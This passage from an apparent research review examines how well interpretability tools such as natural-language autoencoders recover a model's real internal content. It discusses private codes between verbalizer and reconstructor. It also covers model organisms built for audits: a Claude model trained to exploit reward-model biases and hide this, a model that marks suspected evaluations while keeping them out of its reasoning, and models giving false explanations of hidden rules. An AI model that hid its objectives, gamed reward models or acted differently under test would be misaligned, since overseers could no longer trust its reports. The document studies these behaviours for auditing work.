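Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from 60 conversations while preserving their meaning, then measured how far each rebuilt vector moved. On a scale where 100% is the distance to a description of another conversation, the median rewrite moved the vector by only 2.1%, although Denamganaï had predicted substantial damage. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï suggests that any private convention therefore concerns word order rather than word choice. But word order also carries meaning in ordinary English, so a private convention isn't needed to explain this result.

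The median was small, but about 5% of the rewrites moved the vector by more than 25%, and nobody could have identified them by reading the text. Another reservation is that the outside model, like the verbalizer, was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two may have shared habits from before the NLA's training.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto found much clearer private codes. The experiments used small models trained on artificial stories with five variable details. Each story gave a name, a place and an object before the position where Dingeto took the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, went on to paint and found a shell. Dingeto changed each detail in turn and measured the drop in the reconstruction score, which was 0.94 for the full description:

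| Detail in the description | Detail in the story | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false details and hardly at all on the true one. The model had not yet processed any mention of an activity, so "paint" could not have described one. The word carried other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

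Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. In the places where codes occurred, the share of claims that the score depended on fell from 53%–89% with the original reconstructor to 8%–23% with the independent one. The score still depended on the true claims as before, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction.

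These results differ from the others partly because the tests can detect different kinds of code. Paraphrasing "a mirror" as "a looking glass", or translating it into French, keeps the false meaning, so the original reconstructor may still decode it as a compass. Rewriting can expose a code that depends on particular words or formatting, but it can miss a code made of false statements. Replacing the reconstructor can expose both kinds.

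The artificial stories also made codes more likely. The verbalizer filled in all five details even when the activation didn't contain them, so the words for the missing details could carry other information. For the released Qwen NLA, by contrast, Dingeto found that the score depended mainly on the general subject and changed little when the text was paraphrased. This makes a code that depends on exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a convention such as using Portuguese fishing villages to stand for Latin American crafts.

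Denamganaï describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin that comes closest to a replacement test on larger NLAs. Anurin gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss may come from private conventions, and some from differences between the models. A cleaner test would use a reconstructor for the same target, trained only on accurate descriptions by people or an unrelated model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think private codes would probably appear with enough further training.

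### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto also proposes a way to prevent private codes, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. While the target learns to predict text, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the target shares responsibility for their errors:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × classifier loss

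The weight w sets how much the readable facts matter. The correct answers come from the text. The classifiers take the activation directly as input, so there is no intermediate description in which a code could form. The classifiers and the target might still adapt to each other, so Dingeto measures success only with new probes trained afterwards.

This precaution proved necessary in one run with 512 rare words, where the classifiers reached a low error by always reporting that a word was absent. The new probes showed that the training had made nothing easier to read. Giving the rare cases more weight fixed the problem.

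On the artificial stories, RECAP made the chosen facts perfectly readable in all five runs. New NLAs trained on these targets reported those facts correctly almost every time, with both their own reconstructor and an independent one, and no codes appeared. For Mia's story, the description now got the forest and the compass right. It still invented an ending, which the activation could not contain, but this did not affect the score.

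Probes can check a verbalizer's claims. On ordinary targets, 733 of 1,200 claims about the earlier part of the stories were false. Confident probe predictions contradicted only 27 claims, all of them false, and for 63% of the claims the predictions were too uncertain to serve as a check. With RECAP, the probes could check every claim of this kind, and none was false.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on AUROC, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Text-prediction loss rose by an estimated 0.010 nats per token, which means about 1% less probability on the correct next token, though the interval included zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13% to 18% less probability. A new verbalizer reported only 44% of the words correctly, up from 6%.

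Dingeto tested probes on deliberately misleading descriptions, replacing true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. The probes still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model.

RECAP protects only facts chosen in advance. For the next 64 most common words, the probes did no better than on the ordinary model. Most of the gain also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, although using them on every tenth step preserved much of it. Developers can't apply RECAP to a finished model without training it further. The model also may not use the facts that are readable, because replacing the activation hardly changed its behaviour.

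### Whether translated segments fit together

Researchers can also check whether the parts of a translation agree with one another, as in the shuffle test for whale translators. A judge compares the translated turns of a conversation in their original order with a shuffled version. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the original order, so guessing gives 0.5. Six segments have 719 other orders, of which Paradise and colleagues sampled ten. They made each comparison twice, with the two versions swapped, because some judges favour whichever comes first.

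To validate the test, they had fifteen language models translate 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little training data, and sentences from ten invented languages. GPT-5 judged the order, and GPT-4 compared the translations with English reference versions. The table gives the correlations between the two scores:

| Comparison | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
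| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is better at ranking translators over many texts than at checking one translation. The reference articles weren't exact translations, which probably lowered the correlations, but every translator and judge was an OpenAI model, so shared preferences may have raised them.

Paradise and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers at the start of numbered segments. An NLA could pass the test in a similar way. Its descriptions usually quote the last token correctly, so a judge could use the quoted tokens to put the descriptions in order even if everything else in them was false. Researchers would have to remove the quotations before the judge sees the descriptions.

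*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) explains why coherence alone could be enough for this approach. It gives an example with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader knows no Welsh but has four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" is probably "shark". Sharks also eat "eog", which must be salmon, and salmon eat "bennog", which must be herring. From "bwytaodd eog bennog" alone, "eog" could have been shark, salmon or herring, but the other two sentences rule out shark and herring.

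Their first model generalises this example. The target language describes n things, with an average of d facts about each. The source language describes r of the same things, and α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts. After m source sentences, the error of the most plausible translator is at most proportional to

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Adding more sentences shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks when there are more facts about each thing, so a richer language needs less agreement. Simulations with artificial languages showed the same pattern.

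The second model assumes no grammar. A fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose a candidate translator is wrong on a fraction ε of texts. Each wrong translation has a chance α of being nonsense, so the translator gets through m texts without producing any with a probability of roughly

(1 − α)^(εm) ≈ e^(−αεm)

In an invented example, there are a million candidate translators, α is 0.1 and m is 1,000 texts. To be 99% sure that no translator with an error rate above ε survives, we need 1,000,000 × e^(−100ε) to be at most 0.01, which gives ε of about 18%. With 10,000 texts, ε falls to 1.8%. But if the source language has only 1,000 possible messages, repeating them adds no evidence, and ε stays near 18%. In general, the error is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate translators, divided by α times the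 number of distinct texts.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The family of candidates must contain a true translator, but Quine doubted that there is a single correct translation. The main results also require that different messages have different translations, though Goldwasser and colleagues extend the theory to translations that lose information.

The number of candidates is a serious problem for verbalizers. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has about 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. By the rough calculation above, with α = 0.1, ruling out even a translator that was always wrong would take nearly a trillion distinct messages. Many of those settings behave alike, so the real requirement may be far lower, but nobody can assume that a verbalizer is simple enough for the guarantee to apply.

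The theory also needs a way to recognise plausible translations. For whales, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a language model with factual knowledge about animals. No comparable record exists of what a neural network's activations should represent, and a language model would probably rate thoughts that a person might write as more plausible. It might then reject a correct translation of something strange, such as Claude's belief that a user writing in English was really Russian.

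## Tests on models whose secrets or rules are known

Researchers can also train a model to have a secret, rule or flaw that they have chosen, then check whether a translator finds it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. The models that hinted at a secret word in the calibration tests were simple examples. This method provides an answer key only for what the researchers planted, so the rest of the model is as hard to check as any other model.

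### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this auditing game with AI agents as the investigators and an NLA among their tools.

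The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to give answers that reward models will score highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The target was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and hide this.

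The investigating agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and had different tools in different runs. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, but not if the report only identified a habit, such as the one involving chocolate.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
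| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Pretraining data, including the invented documents | No benefit, because search alone did well |
| All training data | Wins rose |

Anthropic reports that agents without an NLA or training data won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. In earlier work, a sparse autoencoder helped only when its training text included the invented documents, whereas this time both tools learned from generic text.

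Agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data. When they had all of it, they mostly searched the data from later stages, where they expected to find the cause. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

When an agent succeeded with the NLA, it had typically asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias, sometimes with a mention of the Oxford study. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already seen to the motive behind it. It did not significantly increase the number of separate quirks they found.

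An auditor with a 12% success rate can repeat the investigation to raise the chance of getting at least one correct report. If runs are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%, after 20 runs. But an auditor without the answer key would have to recognise the two or three correct reports among the 20.

The result also depended on the layer. The NLA read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on this organism had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on activations two thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for the other Claude NLAs, often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor of a new model would not know in advance which layer to read, and with only the deeper NLA might find several strange habits but no motive for them.

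### Where the answer came from

The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, which had been trained on them. Given an activation about chocolate in a recipe, the verbalizer could therefore have added the connection to reward models from what it had learned in training, not from the activation. Li and colleagues saw a verbalizer add learned information in this way with the fantasy people in PersonaQA.

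The failure at the deeper layer is some evidence against this explanation. A verbalizer that relied on its own knowledge could have mentioned reward models there too, since it was already mentioning the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLA training draws out knowledge the organism already has. That would be useful to an auditor even if the knowledge came from the verbalizer's weights, because those weights started as the organism's own. But in that case, the verbalizer's output would not show that the organism was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

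Two controls could separate these possibilities. Researchers could run the same NLA on an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe and see whether the descriptions still mention reward-model bias. They could also start an NLA from the ordinary model and use it to read the organism. The second control looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully.

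Grading is another weak point. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric adapted from earlier work. The researchers thought the old rubric gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. They tuned the grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then left it unchanged. Some clause of this kind was necessary because agents without training data had few other ways to support their conclusions. But under this clause, a description containing the words "known reward model biases" can win the game whether or not those words are true of the activation. Giving agents descriptions taken from an ordinary model would show how often the wording alone is enough to win.

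The game also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because every agent investigated a model that had the hidden motive. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden motive, and that an audit flags 15% of those models and 2% of innocent ones (invented figures). Of 10,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 15 and wrongly flag 198, so only 7% of the flagged models would have a hidden motive. Researchers could measure the real rate by including innocent models in the game without telling the agents which kind they have.

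### How training affects what a translator can find

A planted secret may be easier to read than a flaw that develops naturally. Researchers make most model organisms by training a finished model on a small dataset that is almost entirely about the secret. This narrow training can leave traces in the activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They produced 61 models with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find simply because the model showed it more often.

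One method was meant to resemble natural training. The researchers repeated one of the original training stages of OLMo2-1B, an open model, with some of the examples changed, and the model learned to prefer Italian food along with everything else it learned in that stage. They could do this because the model's developers had published all its training data. The researchers trained another 96 models on transcripts written by models that already had a quirk.

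They tried to find the quirks with activation oracles and three other tools. In most comparisons, the easiest model to read was substantially easier than the hardest, although the models behaved alike. Quirks from the more natural method were often harder to find than those from the standard methods, and quirks learned from another model's transcripts were generally much harder still. The other methods ranked differently depending on the quirk, the tool and the base model.

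A success on one organism may therefore depend on how its makers trained it. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the study did not test NLAs. It also lacked a naturally occurring quirk for comparison, so it doesn't establish which training method produces the most lifelike organism.

### Rules that a model will not explain

A tool can also appear to work because the organism would have revealed its secret in conversation. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To account for it, they trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, and controlled how the models explained their decisions.

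Each input had ten fields. In one scenario, the fields described a car and the model decided whether to buy it. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields, such as "yes if the oversight level is low and the estimated risk is above 70". Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned only to decide. Because the rule was in the model's weights and not its prompt, a tool could not find it by recovering the input.

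An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same inputs. It wrote down a rule, and a second language model used this rule to predict the decisions on 90 new inputs. These are the average accuracies, with 90% intervals of about two points either way:

| Information besides the ten examples | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
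|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching helped reliably. Both estimate how strongly each field affects the decision. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into likely next words, did no better than the examples alone.

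To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what determined each tool's score for a field. Whether the field was in the rule accounted for an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens mostly reflected what the model had read, rather than what it used.

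Even relevance patching was better at finding the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. Its F1 score for naming the fields was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone, and this gain was much larger than its gain in predicting decisions. A tree also has thresholds, such as the risk above which the answer changes, and with four fields every method predicted only about 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

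The baseline could also have been stronger. A simple program given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1% when the models gave no explanation and 78.5% when they gave a false one. Relevance patching beat it by less than three points in the first case and by 0.2 points in the second. Real auditors don't usually know the form of a hidden rule, but the result shows how much of a tool's apparent contribution can come from a weak reader.

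Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already provide. With the best possible use of everything available,

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

If I is 0.005, the tool can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points. If the model's own explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

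*Pando* did not test verbalizers or NLAs, and its simple rules may be unlike anything a large model learns naturally. But if a tool can't find a two-field rule in a two-billion-parameter model, there is little reason to trust it to find a more complicated one.

### A label for every prompt

A model's secret word stays the same in every conversation, but its suspicion that it is being tested can change from one conversation to the next. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that provides a separate label for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that write the symbol § in an answer when they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the symbol and any mention of testing out of its written reasoning.

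The researchers took activations before the symbol appeared and tried to predict whether it would. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely later on, and here it compared words about evaluation with words about real use. The oracle had to say whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. These are AUROC scores for the best version of each tool, just before the model began to reason:

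| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool worked on all four sets, and on Triggers all three were close to guessing. The high scores on BBH are hard to attribute to the tools, because the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The oracle's training added little, since the original model scored up to 0.580 when the researchers gave it the same activations and questions. The medians probably overstate the tools' performance, because the researchers chose the best of ten probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings by their results on these same prompts.

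The answer key is also flawed. The organism wrote the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. Its use of the symbol correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-style questions (rank correlation 0.42) but not with that model's remarks about being tested for safety (−0.09). On tests where it acted as an agent, the organism wrote the symbol at most 6.3% of the time, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

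The symbol therefore mostly indicates whether a prompt looks like an exam question. A translator that correctly detected suspicion during a safety test could score lower because the organism had not written the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's measure of unspoken test awareness would do better.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

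In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) created a test with known answers without planting a secret or rule in a model. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to see what changes it. Researchers can then score an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the results of the edits, even if they don't know the true explanation.

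In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because CHIVE had considered each one worth testing. Another language model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA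 or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's predictions over those it made from the conversation alone, and the NLA made them much worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied the number of tool calls.

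The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained some notation in a piece of code as a way to prevent compiler optimisation. The claim to be judged was that Gemma would give this explanation even without the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but nothing specific to that code, so the predictor correctly raised its estimated probability that the claim was true from 0.25 to 0.72.

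In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor read a description stating that one caused the other for only three of the 479 true claims. Hints of a causal link were more common, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised AUROC by only 0.001. So a description can be true of the activation and still leave out the fact about processing that a reader needs.

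A planted secret often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as a word that occurs nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can find it by looking for the odd item. The natural causes in this test were already in the prompt, so they didn't stand out. This difference may explain why the same tools did better on model organisms.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs help researchers think of explanations. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked each model for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the replies in Russian, they scored guesses against the faulty training data. They did not test whether the models would guess that Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, the clue that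 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought nobody would have asked about.

CHIVE covers only behaviour that a clear edit to the prompt can change, so a researcher could make the edit instead of using a translator. The test also barred the predictor from changing activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how well a perfect translator would score. The result is still a bad sign for cases such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, where a researcher has no simple edit to check against.

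### Looking for unwritten reasoning

Another test used maths problems to see whether an NLA can reveal the steps a model takes before it writes anything. Researchers gave about 900 competition problems to three open models, made them answer immediately, and used an NLA to describe the activation at the last token before the answer. They knew the correct answer and the model's answer but had nothing to check the intermediate steps against, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each description showed reasoning that could have led to the model's answer.

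The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each got 45 of them right and 78 wrong:

| What the description contained | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, anywhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps leading to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
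| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B were much worse. One of the best for Gemma concerned the slope of a line through two points. It gave the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

Even these successes may not translate Gemma's reasoning, because the verbalizer may have filled in the steps itself, which is easier when the answer is right. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem text alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as accurately from the best of ten imitations as from the real description, but usually less accurately from a single imitation.

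The rebuilding score was also too coarse to check the numbers in a calculation. The researchers varied only the price in a problem about buying cans of soup. Always guessing the average activation across these versions gave a smaller error than any of the three NLAs did, so each NLA's FVE within this problem was below 0.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote much more convincing solutions when it could read the activations for the problem's text. But it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problem itself. Fluent writing could also mislead the judge, which sometimes skipped its own reasoning and gave invented solutions high marks for coherence.

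The steps may be missing because the models had not yet worked them out by the layer the NLAs read, about two thirds of the way through. In a small experiment, a probe predicted the first digit of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer it did no better than always guessing 1.

Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set came with a description that gave a reasonably convincing reason for the mistake. One problem asked for the smallest positive whole number n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, it was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime", a number that passes a test for primes without being one. That would explain the answer, because 561 is the smallest of a well-known type of pseudoprime.

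When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and added the resulting vector to Gemma's activation, Gemma answered 6. But vectors made for other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time. Across 65 promising cases, the matching edit corrected 11 answers, and an edit from another, randomly chosen problem corrected 10.
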